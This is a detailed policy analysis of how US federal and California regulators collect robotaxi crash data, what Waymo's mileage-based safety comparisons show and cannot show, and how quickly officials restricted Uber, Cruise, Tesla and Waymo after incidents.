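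The order, which NHTSA calls "an early-warning mechanism", gives earlier warning of a defect than waiting for a company to file a recall, but for most of the events above the warning would come only after someone had been hit. NHTSA went further in principle in the 2023 version, writing that identifying defects "does not and should not wait for injuries or deaths to occur". The agency left that passage out in 2025, though the underlying law did not change. When its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, warned the industry six weeks later about cars obstructing emergency crews, he must have relied mostly on other sources, because the order does not collect reports of such events.

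A report to NHTSA can lead to a fix even when there was no serious crash. Zoox had to report that one of its cars had driven into a smoky fire scene, though no harm resulted, and it fixed its small fleet within weeks. One case can't show that near-miss reports would usually work so well.

Commenters also asked for mileage. NHTSA replied that it did not design the order to support "apples-to-apples" comparisons and that it can request mileage when it investigates. This is reasonable for finding defects, because a single strange crash can justify an inquiry whatever the rate. But readers of the public data cannot tell whether a company with 50 crashes drives badly or drives a lot. NHTSA's guide to the data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, lists further problems. Some companies receive detailed records from their cars at once, while others learn of a crash only if the owner complains,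 so better monitoring can make a company look worse. One crash can also generate several reports, and companies have sometimes confused automated driving with Level 2. Because of the 2025 changes, a fall in reported minor crashes after June of that year may reflect less reporting rather than fewer crashes.

Several other objections concerned who decides what counts and who checks it:

- Marsh (2026), in *Proposed Amendments to Standing General Order 2021-01*, writing for the company Robo Shepherd, called "crash" a loaded term that covers events a manufacturer can't influence. NHTSA kept the definition because it spares companies subjective judgements. This seems right, since a company should not be the one to decide that its car was blameless before anyone else has looked.
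- The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, wanted five business days instead of five calendar days. NHTSA answered that companies can file early and that it had already abolished the one-day deadline.
- Two commenters wanted independent verification. NHTSA replied that this would delay reports meant to arrive while the evidence is fresh, and that it already compares them with police reports, news stories and complaints. Such checks can find a missing report only if someone outside the company noticed the crash.
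- Others, including state transport departments, raised the problem of confidential information. Companies may ask NHTSA to withhold the system's version, whether the car was within its operating limits, and the narrative, which Tesla long withheld entirely. NHTSA said the law bars it from sharing this material even with state governments.

### Renewal and the 2026 federal rules

The order itself runs until April 2028, three years after NHTSA issued the current version. In its update of 31 July 2026, the agency reported no decision on the paperwork approval, but the Cybercab reports show companies were still filing in the autumn.

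NHTSA also plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. At the end of July it was still drafting the proposal, so there was no text to comment on. A regulation would be harder to weaken or strengthen than the order, because the agency would have to propose any change publicly and consider comments first. Its chief counsel signed the 2025 amendment to the order without that procedure.

A separate rule could eventually cover events that crash reports miss. NHTSA wants to define "behavioral competencies" for driverless cars, with repeatable tests for each. If one of them were stopping for a school bus, a car that failed the test would violate a federal standard before it put any child at risk. Morrison hopes to finish the rule before President Trump's term ends, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Sidley's *The Department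 of Transportation's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026) casts doubt on that timeline because NHTSA has not yet proposed a rule.

NHTSA is moving faster to remove old requirements than to introduce tests of how driverless cars behave. The July agenda lists eight rulemakings to adapt ten vehicle standards to cars without human drivers, and NHTSA has already proposed changes to those on gear displays, windscreen defrosting, wipers and brakes. Most of these changes are sensible, since a car without a driver has little need for wipers. But they make it easier to put more driverless cars on the road while tests of their behaviour are still only planned.

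In June 2026 the United States also voted for a United Nations regulation on automated driving. The draft that NHTSA had circulated in January covered safety cases and monitoring after deployment. American companies would have to follow the regulation only if NHTSA wrote it into its own rules.

### California's reports

California began collecting reports of problems short of a crash much earlier. Since 2014 it has required companies with testing permits to report "disengagements", in which a safety driver takes over because the technology has failed or for some other safety reason. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million* (2026) covers test miles driven in the year to November 2025.

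A disengagement can be a real near miss, but the number of disengagements is a poor measure of safety because it depends on where a company tests and how cautious its drivers are. A company could lower the number by testing on easier streets, or by telling its drivers to wait longer before intervening, which would make testing more dangerous. The DMV warns that the reports are not meant for comparing companies. Their largest omission is commercial service, because companies don't have to report disengagements under a deployment permit. The reports therefore exclude Waymo's ordinary passenger trips, which have nobody at the wheel to take over.

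In the draft of its 2026 regulations, the DMV proposed replacing disengagement reports with more specific data. Companies would report their mileage, failures of the driving system and "immobilizations", in which a driverless car gets stuck. During testing, they would also report hard braking on roads with speed limits of 35 miles an hour or more. Braking would count as hard if it exceeded 5 metres per second squared (about half the acceleration due to gravity) for at least half a second and cut the car's speed by 3 metres per second (nearly 7 miles an hour).

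Hard braking is easy to log and leaves little to dispute, but it reveals only the hazards that the software noticed. Uber's car in Tempe did not brake before it hit the pedestrian, and a robotaxi that drives past a stopped school bus may not brake either. The speed limit also excludes most streets in central San Francisco, where many of the difficult encounters happen.

Police can now issue notices of noncompliance for traffic violations, which fills part of this gap because a notice requires neither a crash nor hard braking. Together with immobilization reports, these notices could put all five events above on the state's record. But the school bus and closed lane violations would be recorded only if an officer learned of them and decided to act, so a rise in notices could mean worse driving or just more attentive police.

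The DMV also proposed to align its crash reports with the federal order of June 2025. California has long required testing companies to report any collision that causes damage or injury, so the change would presumably bring the $1,000 rule into the state's data too. NHTSA encourages such alignment, and one aim of its wider policy is to replace what it calls an "onerous patchwork" of state laws. One set of forms would save companies work, but if states also dropped the reports that the federal order doesn't require, nobody would systematically collect data on immobilizations or traffic violations.

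### How aviation reports near misses

American aviation began collecting reports of near misses nationally after a crash that sharing an earlier near miss might have prevented. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

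The Aviation Safety Reporting System followed in 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send voluntary reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names and publishes information that others can learn from. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, but this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

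A robotaxi has no pilot to report a mistake, but it records far more than a pilot would remember. Companies may not want to share those records, for fear of bad publicity or of giving a competitor useful information. A neutral body could collect confidential reports of near misses and circulate the technical lessons, so that when one company's cars have trouble with cones or school buses, the others test for the same problem. The number and type of events would have to stay public, because cities and passengers also need to know how often the cars fail.

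Voluntary reports can't measure how often something happens, in aviation or on the road, because nobody knows how many people didn't report. They are more useful for finding out why it happens. If a poor camera view caused the Waymo remote assistant's mistake about the school bus in Austin, the assistant was the person best placed to report it, and after such a report other companies could have checked what their own assistants see.

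## How safe is safe enough, and how many miles it takes to know

The federal order doesn't require companies to report mileage, but Waymo publishes its own, so outsiders can calculate how often its cars crash. Waymo's latest figures cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. About a third were in Phoenix and most of the rest in the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. The company calculates that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

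The reduction is large enough that most of the objections to it, even if correct, would not eliminate it. But it covers only injuries on city streets, and Waymo's cars have not yet driven enough miles to show whether they kill fewer people.

### How Waymo makes the comparison

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it files with NHTSA. For human drivers, its researchers use police crash records and official mileage estimates from the same counties. They include only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road where the robotaxis operate, excluding freeways. They also weight the human figures towards the districts where Waymo drives most, because dense districts have more crashes. The resulting human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

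The researchers count every crash regardless of fault, and injuries to anyone involved, inside or outside the robotaxi. They also count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, so a collision between two human drivers adds two to the human total, while a collision between a Waymo car and a human driver adds one to Waymo's. The average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so critics who compare robotaxis with the number of human crashes make robotaxis look almost twice as bad as they are.

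NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury crash rate to allow for this. Without the adjustment, Waymo's injury crash rate would be about 74% lower than that of human drivers, instead of 82% lower. Waymo makes no such adjustment for crashes in which an airbag inflated, which were also 82% less frequent, or for those with a serious injury or death, which were 95% less frequent.

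Chance could have changed the main result only slightly. Waymo's rate implies about 182 injury crashes, against about 1,020 for human drivers. If we treat the human figure as exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 79% to 85%. For serious injuries and deaths, the counts are about 3 for Waymo and 58 for human drivers, and the interval is wider, at roughly 85% to 99%. These intervals don't account for errors in the human benchmark.

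Waymo's researchers have published the method in a peer-reviewed journal, *Traffic Injury Prevention*. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2023) applied it to the first 7.1 million miles. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) extended it to 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash, and found no type in which Waymo did significantly worse than human drivers. Waymo also lets anyone download the data and repeat the calculation.

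### Which crashes Waymo avoids

The reduction varies a great deal by type of crash. The table gives the main types of injury crash in Waymo's latest figures.

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
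| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Following another collision | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions, and in most of those another vehicle probably hit the robotaxi. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) covers 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, including 24 in which the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light.

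The review found only one crash in which a moving Waymo car hit someone and could plausibly bear some responsibility. In January 2026, a car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica during drop-off time. According to Waymo, the car braked from 17 mph to 6 mph before the impact, faster than a human could have. The car was 40 feet outside a 15 mph zone, and a careful driver might already have been going more slowly.

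Understanding AI had to rely largely on Waymo's own descriptions, which may favour the company. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) tested for this problem by having a language model classify crashes from robotaxi companies' own narratives. In 26 rear-end or similar collisions, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven that way.

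### Independent checks

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo and human crash rates for 2021 to 2024. Its researchers removed duplicate reports and incidents that were not real crashes, then judged which of the rest an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Only 22% of 736 crashes qualified. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) counted 64 of these in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's injury crash rate was 81% lower than that of human drivers, almost the same reduction as Waymo reported.

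The IIHS and Waymo results differ much more for individual cities than overall. In San Francisco, IIHS found 35% fewer crashes, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. In Austin, IIHS found 4% more crashes, though it had few to count, while Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes. IIHS's city figures include crashes that only damaged property, and they stop before Waymo did most of its driving in Austin. Waymo's weighting towards dense districts probably also widens the gap in San Francisco. The overall result is therefore more reliable than the figure for any one city.

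Insurance claims support the overall result too. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million miles by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, which found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Compared with people driving the newest cars, the reductions were still 86% and 90%. Liability claims depend partly on who was at fault, so they come closer to measuring the crashes Waymo caused, although the study was not independent of Waymo.

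Jang compared the types of crash that robotaxis and human drivers have, which doesn't require mileage data. Between 2021 and 2024, single-vehicle crashes' share of robotaxi crashes was at most 56% of their share of human drivers' crashes. For crashes in which one car turns across another's path, the figure was at most 46%. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about one-eighth as often as they were hit from behind, whereas the two are equally common for human drivers. These results can't show how often robotaxis crash, but they fit the pattern in Waymo's table.

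*A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, an independent study by Abdel-Aty and Ding, found automated vehicles less likely than human-driven ones to have an accident in most conditions, but about five times as likely at dawn or dusk and twice as likely when turning. The study combined driverless cars with cars that only assist a human driver, so it is weak evidence about Waymo. Still, Waymo cannot adjust its benchmark for the time of day, because the official mileage estimates are annual averages, so its overall results could hide a weakness at dusk.

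### Empty cars and extra miles

Critics object that an empty robotaxi has nobody inside to injure. Jang found that 52% of the more serious driverless crashes involved an empty car. Someone was injured in 28% of all these crashes, but in 44% of those where the robotaxi had people in it. If Waymo's injury rate rose in the same proportion, it would be about 72% below the human rate instead of 82%. This is a rough estimate, because Jang's data are older and include Cruise.

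Waymo replies that it counts injuries outside the car, and that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside. This is a good answer, because crashes that set off an airbag fell by as much as injury crashes did. Empty cars explain some of the drop in injury crashes, but not most of it.

Empty cars also add miles that nobody would otherwise have driven, and almost half of Waymo's California miles are driven without a passenger. Even if all of those miles are counted as extra, injury crashes per mile of passenger travel would be about 64% below the rate for average drivers. Human taxis drive empty miles too. At Waymo's present rate, five to six of its miles carry the injury risk of one human-driven mile, so the service reduces injuries as long as at least one in every five or so of its miles replaces a mile that a person would have driven. A trip that replaces a bus ride or a walk may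 not reduce injuries. Waymo uses the wrong calculation when it argues that robotaxis would have to increase total traffic by more than 80% to cause a net rise in crashes.

Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also pointed out that Waymo's cars travel only on mapped urban roads. Comparing them with human drivers in the same cities partly answers this objection, but it doesn't justify assuming the same reduction in snow, in the countryside or on freeways. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles to include them. The 82% figure is therefore compatible with California's decision to bar Waymo's cars from freeways in November 2026.

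### What the crash rate leaves out

On a rainy Saturday in October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo car that was not equipped for freeway driving onto Highway 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right lane, just past a slip road. Two minutes later, an SUV trying to get round it collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet, according to Understanding AI. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

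Waymo's comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, so this one would not have counted even on a city street. The company applies this rule for consistency, because police records also omit human-driven cars that weren't touched. But robotaxis probably stop in strange places more often than people do, in which case the rule excludes more of the harm they cause. When critics ask about unexpected stops, Waymo correctly answers that it counts collisions with its stopped cars, but it doesn't count crashes in which other drivers hit each other while avoiding a stopped Waymo.

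The crash rate also doesn't measure what a car does after a crash. In Scottsdale, Arizona, in November 2025, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo car, which braked and ran over his foot at four miles an hour. The car stayed on his foot for more than eight minutes, until emergency crews lifted it off. The foot was not broken. A car should usually stay still after it hits someone, a rule that seemed obvious after the Cruise crash, but remote staff need a quick way to make exceptions.

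The Waymo car at the Austin shooting held up an ambulance for about two minutes, according to The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026), but this did not affect the rate because there was no crash. A company could also double its illegal passes of school buses and still report a lower injury rate than the year before.

### How many miles it takes to learn about deaths

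At least three people have died in crashes that involved a driverless Waymo car:

- In January 2025 a Tesla travelling at about 95 miles an hour hit several cars in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo that was waiting at a red light, according to Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks such cases. One man died.
- In September 2025 a motorcyclist in Tempe ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian. Another driver then ran over the motorcyclist and fled, as Boing Boing (2025) reported.
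- In August 2026 a car hit a man in Dallas, and he was thrown into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

Nothing in these accounts suggests that Waymo's software caused any of the deaths. The company does not publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically meaningful result.

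The reasoning behind this goes back to a 2016 study by RAND, an American research organisation, which asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove themselves. Suppose that deaths occur independently at a constant rate of *r* per mile. The probability of a fleet driving *N* miles without any is then e^(−*rN*). The 95% upper limit is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

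e^(−*rN*) = 0.05, so *rN* ≈ 3 and *r* ≈ 3/*N*.

A fleet with no deaths in 100 million miles could still have a true rate as high as 3 per 100 million. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports an American rate of about 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles from 2014 to 2023. To bring the upper limit on its own rate down to 1.4, a fleet needs to drive about 214 million miles without a death. To bring it down to 1.1, the fleet needs about 273 million. *Certified Control* (2021) gives a figure of 275 million miles, the same as RAND's.

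Any death raises the requirement. As an illustration, take a human rate of 1.25 per 100 million miles, in the middle of the range:

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.25 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 240 million |
| 1 | about 380 million |
| 2 | about 500 million |

A fleet whose true death rate was 80% below the human rate would have only a 55% chance of passing the test of driving 240 million miles without a death. After one death, it would need to drive roughly 140 million more miles without another. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) studies the same problem with a method that also gives weight to earlier evidence about the system. It finds that the number of extra miles depends on how long the clean record was before the death and how strong a claim the company wants to restore.

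Two of the three Waymo deaths fall within the 271.3 million miles. The best estimate is therefore 0.7 deaths per 100 million miles, but the upper limit, by the same method, is about 2.3, nearly twice the illustrative human rate. This comparison is crude, partly because each death counts fully against Waymo, even if other drivers caused it, while the national rate spreads each death over the miles of all vehicles. That makes Waymo look worse, but the comparison also favors Waymo because the national rate includes fast rural roads where Waymo doesn't drive.

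Waymo has also simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. That is encouraging, but replaying human crashes can't reveal deaths that only a robotaxi would cause. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian in 2023 had that kind of failure, and engineers would not have known to test for it from records of human crashes.

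### A fault that occurs once in ten million miles

Rare faults raise a different problem, because how soon they appear depends on the size of the fleet. Suppose, for illustration, that a new fault appears on average once in 10 million miles.

| | Fleet drives 1 million miles a week | Fleet drives 5 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait for the first occurrence | 10 weeks | 2 weeks |
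| Wait with a 95% chance of at least one | 30 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Average number in a year | 5 | 26 |
| Average number during an eight-week repair | 0.8 | 4 |

The larger column is close to Waymo's actual mileage, which the company reported early in 2026 as more than 4 million miles a week. Road testing before release would be very unlikely to expose the fault, with a 0.5% chance of encountering it in the 50,000 miles that California requires at each stage.

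The larger fleet encounters the fault sooner, but after the same number of miles, so the public has run the same risk by then. The larger fleet then repeats the fault more often before it is fixed. Waymo took eight weeks from the first school-bus event it knew of to update its last car. In that time, the larger fleet would repeat the fault about four times, and the smaller one less than once. As a fleet grows, its company has to find and fix faults faster to keep the number of repetitions the same.

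The first occurrence may also go unnoticed. If only one in twenty causes harm, the first injury comes after 200 million miles on average, which takes 40 weeks at the higher mileage and almost four years at the lower. Until then, a company that tracked only its injury rate would not detect the problem.

### New software and old evidence

All of these calculations assume that the system stays the same, but Waymo changes its software often. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) made this a central objection to proving safety by mileage. It calculated that a company would need 30 billion miles to show that its cars were a thousand times safer than people, and asked whether that evidence would still hold if "a single line of code" changed. *Certified Control* goes further and holds that any code change invalidates the earlier record.

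That is too strict in practice. Most updates leave most of the driving unchanged, so a car that rarely hit pedestrians last month will probably rarely hit them this month. But the old miles don't show which behaviour an update has changed. Waymo's record of more than 100 million miles did not show that its August 2025 release would send some cars past stopped school buses.

Waymo defends pooling data from all its versions by arguing that smaller samples would give less certain results and that most of the miles are recent anyway. Pooling does not seem to have hidden a general decline in safety. Over its first 71.1 million miles, Waymo reported 34 crashes in which an airbag inflated in any vehicle, or 0.48 per million miles. By June 2026 the total was 79, so there were about 45 more in the next 200 million miles, or 0.22 per million. New cities or changes in method may explain part of the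 fall, but later versions seem to have been safer overall.

An average over 200 million miles is very weak evidence about a version that has been on the road for three weeks. At 4 million miles a week, that version has driven about 12 million miles. Even with no deaths in that distance, the upper limit on its death rate is 25 per 100 million miles, or twenty times the human rate. For each new release, the company must therefore rely on simulation, test drives and reasons to think the change is harmless.

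### Four thresholds for deployment

Regulators and companies have proposed several standards for letting cars drive without a human, and Waymo's crash record bears on them unequally.

**Better than the average driver.** Waymo meets this standard for injury crashes on the streets it serves. But the average includes people driving drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, so a robotaxi could beat it and still drive worse than most sober people. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for attentive, unimpaired drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Instead, it compares its software with a model of such a driver in simulated conflicts.

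**Being as good as a careful and competent driver** is the standard that Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses for the safety principles that automated cars must satisfy. It is hard to apply as a crash rate because the same mileage is missing. It is often easier to apply than an average when judging conduct, because a careful driver does not pass a school bus while its stop arms are out, whatever their record elsewhere. By that test, Waymo's school-bus fault was a clear failure even though nobody was hurt.

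Waymo says it releases a system only when it has established the "absence of unreasonable risk". Its staff group the possible hazards and set acceptance criteria before deployment. Judging hazards separately prevents a drop in junction crashes from offsetting a danger to road workers. But "unreasonable" isn't defined by a number, and the company that wants to deploy the system chooses the criteria.

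**A reviewed safety case** justifies a decision rather than setting a level of safety, so a regulator can combine it with any of the other standards. It is the only one that works before a system has driven many miles, which is why California now requires it. Its quality depends on whether reviewers can find the hazard the company missed. Waymo already had a safety case process when it released the software that drove past school buses.

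Waymo says explicitly that it uses its safety case, not its crash comparison, to decide whether a car is "safe enough". It is right to rely on the safety case first, since a company can't collect crash statistics until it has deployed. But this means the crash figures Waymo publicizes are a check on past decisions, and the public sees much less of the reasoning behind the next one.

Continued checking also needs better data than regulators now have. IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because no other company volunteered its driverless mileage. Regulators can't enforce a standard of beating the average driver against a company that doesn't disclose that mileage. IIHS president David Harkey said the present system "isn't good enough" to monitor a large expansion continuously.

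### Deploying early or waiting

RAND also made the best-known argument for early deployment. In a later study, it compared releasing cars slightly safer than human drivers with waiting for much safer ones, and found that waiting usually led to more deaths. Abdel-Aty and Ding report RAND's estimate that cars only 10% safer than the typical driver when introduced could prevent about 600,000 American deaths over 35 years.

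Most of that number cannot come from the initial 10% safety advantage. The United States had 36,560 road deaths in 2018. If cars 10% safer than human drivers had replaced all of them at once and never improved, they would have prevented about 3,700 deaths a year, or 128,000 over 35 years. The rest has to come from the cars getting much safer after release. The argument for deploying early therefore depends heavily on deployment making the cars improve faster than they would otherwise.

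Experience partly supports this. Waymo's airbag crash rate fell as its mileage grew, and its freeway and school-bus faults were discovered on public roads after its tests had missed them. Delay also leads to injuries that deployment would have prevented, although nobody can identify the people affected. Waymo estimated early in 2026 that it was preventing one serious-injury crash about every eight days. If that is right, and if its passengers would otherwise have travelled with average drivers, grounding the whole fleet for a month would lead to three or four more such crashes.

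Philip Koopman's case for waiting starts with who bears the risk. He argues that a lower death toll is not enough if the technology shifts harm onto more vulnerable people, such as pedestrians or children. Suppose road deaths fell from 100 to 80 a year, but pedestrian deaths within that total rose from 20 to 35. Drivers and passengers would be much safer, but more pedestrians would die, and they had not agreed to the risk. Most people would rightly hesitate to call that safer without qualification. Koopman also rejects the idea that a good average excuses individual cases of negligent driving, since the law does not let a careful driver run one red light a year.

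Waymo's injury data count against a broad shift of this kind. Injury crashes with pedestrians fell by 93%, more than the overall figure, and those with cyclists fell by 86%. But the pedestrian category does not separate out children at bus stops or workers in closed lanes, the people whom Waymo's known faults endangered. The cars could make walking in San Francisco much safer and still make working on Highway 101 somewhat more dangerous.

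The two sides therefore disagree partly about measurable facts. Supporters of early deployment expect public driving to improve the cars much faster than simulation and supervised testing would. Koopman's argument is stronger if supervised testing improves them nearly as fast. The case for early deployment also depends on the gains reaching the people most exposed to new kinds of failure, and checking this requires counts of dangerous encounters with school buses, road works and emergency crews. Both sides also make assumptions about how quickly a company will notice a serious fault and restrict its cars.

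Waymo's record makes the original form of the dispute somewhat dated, because its cars are far more than 10% better than average at avoiding injuries in the cities it serves. The argument still fully applies to newer companies with little driverless mileage, and to Waymo when it expands to freeways or snow. In these cases, waiting can mean keeping the cars off certain roads, or off the streets at certain hours, as Austin's schools asked, while they keep driving where their record is good.

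## How much harm came before regulators acted: the cases compared

The harm before officials restricted a robotaxi service has ranged from no injuries to a death. Restrictions that keep the cars off certain roads but let them drive elsewhere are fairly new. In the table, "action" means the first official limit on the cars or, if there was none, a recall. The "decisive event" is the one that seems to have prompted the action.

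| Case | First known event | Deaths and injuries | Events before action | Days from decisive event to action | Who acted, and on what ground | Scope | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber in Arizona | Minor crashes from September 2016 | One death | 37 crashes and incidents, then the fatal one | 8 | Governor, by instruction to the state transport department | All Uber's automated testing in Arizona | Uber closed its Arizona programme in May 2018 |
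| Cruise fleet cut | Blocked fire engine, April 2022 | One injury, not severe | 92 street incidents in half of 2022 alone | 1 | California DMV, by request | Half the San Francisco fleet | Overtaken by the suspension |
| Cruise suspension | Dragging, 2 October 2023 | One severe injury | 1 | 22 | California DMV: unsafe vehicles, misrepresentation, unreasonable risk | All driverless cars in California | General Motors ended funding in December 2024 |
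| Tesla in Texas | June 2025 | No severe injury known | At least 41 crashes by September 2026 | No restriction known | NHTSA made inquiries | – | Service continues |
| School buses | 22 September 2025 | None known | 19 violations in Austin alone | 71, from the first event | Waymo, by a recall for a safety defect during a NHTSA inquiry | Software in 3,067 cars | Incidents continued; NHTSA is reviewing the fix |
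| Power cut | 20 December 2025 | None known; one ambulance 40 minutes late | 1,593 stops | No restriction known | CPUC sought data | – | Waymo changed its software and procedures |
| Freeway closures | 11 April 2026 | None | 24 incursions | 6 | California DMV: imminent hazard | Driverless cars on California freeways | In force in late November 2026 |

### Measuring the delay

More severe harm did not bring a faster response. The DMV barred Waymo from freeways six days after three of its cars entered a closure without hurting anyone, but took 22 days to suspend Cruise after a severe injury. One reason is that the DMV did not have the full Cruise video until 13 October 2023, whereas in November 2026 nobody disputed where Waymo's cars had gone.

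The six-day figure is also somewhat misleading, because it starts from the last major incident before the order. The delay was 214 days counted from the first incursion in Phoenix, and 177 days counted from the seven Bay Area incursions in May. Picking the decisive event in hindsight nearly always makes a regulator look fast. Likewise, the one-day response that led to Cruise's fleet cut becomes 16 months when counted from the blocked fire engine in April 2022. Robotaxis were still blocking San Francisco's streets in July 2026.

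The number of earlier events is a poor guide to how much warning officials had. Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and incidents before the Tempe crash, but NTSB investigators found only two in which the car struck something, a bent bollard and a parked car. Uber's cars had also driven the route about 50,000 times. Arizona officials could not have learned from this record that the software could not handle a pedestrian outside a crosswalk, and they did not have the record anyway. They told investigators that they had collected no safety information from the companies, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*.

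### Company pauses and official orders

A company can usually stop its cars faster than a regulator can. Uber halted its road tests the day after the Tempe crash, a week before the governor acted. Waymo suspended its San Francisco service during the power cut, and took its cars off the freeways the day after the May 2026 incursions. But in 2023 Cruise paused its driverless cars outside California only after the DMV had suspended its permits.

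The company also decides when to end its pause. Waymo returned to public freeway service in late July 2026 after concluding that its changes were good enough, and its cars were entering closed lanes again by October. The November order gave that decision to the DMV. According to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), Waymo must now provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operating limits. The order covers driverless testing as well as passenger service, but Paoletto reported that Waymo would keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car.

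Cruise's fleet cut in August 2023 was somewhere between a voluntary pause and an order. Hull (2023), in *San Francisco orders Cruise to cut robotaxi fleet by half*, described state officials as ordering the reduction, but the DMV's own statement, quoted in Fox Business' *California DMV requests Cruise to halve driverless car fleet*, used the word "requested". Cruise had little choice, however, because the department reserved the right to suspend its permits, as KQED's *Cruise Robotaxi Fleet Will Be Halved After 2 Crashes in San Francisco* reported. An informal request is quick and easy to reverse, but the department does not have to give a legal ground that the company or the public could contest.

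A company's voluntary pause can also remove the pressure on a regulator to order one. According to KQED, the DMV's spokesman referred in November 2026 to "prior restrictions and corrective actions" that followed the May incursions, but did not say who had imposed the restrictions. If he meant Waymo's own pause, the department had relied on the company's judgement for almost six months.

### Testing five possible triggers

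| Case | Severe harm | Repetition after a promised fix | Concealment | Public video | Power to restrict | Official limit on the cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes, through the governor | Yes |
| Cruise fleet cut | No | Unclear | No | Unclear | Yes | Yes, by request |
| Cruise suspension | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tesla | No | Unclear | No | Yes | None in Texas until May 2026 | None known |
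| School buses | No | Yes | No | Yes | None in Texas until May 2026 | None known |
| Power cut | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | None known |
| Freeway closures | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

**Severity** could explain the restrictions in the two worst cases, but officials also restricted services after much less harm. The passenger's injury in the fire-truck crash was not severe, and Cruise said its cars had encountered emergency vehicles more than 168,000 times in the first seven months of 2023, but the DMV still sought the cut. Hitting a vulnerable person does not always lead to a restriction either. NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, but no limit on the service seems to have followed.

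**Repetition after a promised fix** was central to the freeway order, but the school-bus fault also persisted after an update and led only to an investigation of the recall. The difference more likely arose because the California DMV could close freeways to Waymo, while no Texas agency had a comparable power when most of the known Austin violations occurred. The school-bus fault was not obviously less dangerous. In one Austin incident, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

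Concealment contributed to only one restriction, Cruise's suspension, for which the DMV cited misrepresentation as a legal ground. Tesla and Waymo withheld information, but neither lost permission to operate. Tesla kept its crash narratives confidential with NHTSA's permission, and Waymo initially refused to disclose how many cars had stalled in the power cut.

California has since made it easier to act against a company that gives an incomplete account. Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the department can restrict or suspend a permit on 30 days' notice if a company responds to a data request with misleading information or fails to respond on time. To act immediately on grounds of dishonesty, the department must still find that the company "misrepresented" safety information, so a company in Cruise's position could dispute whether leaving information out counts as misrepresentation.

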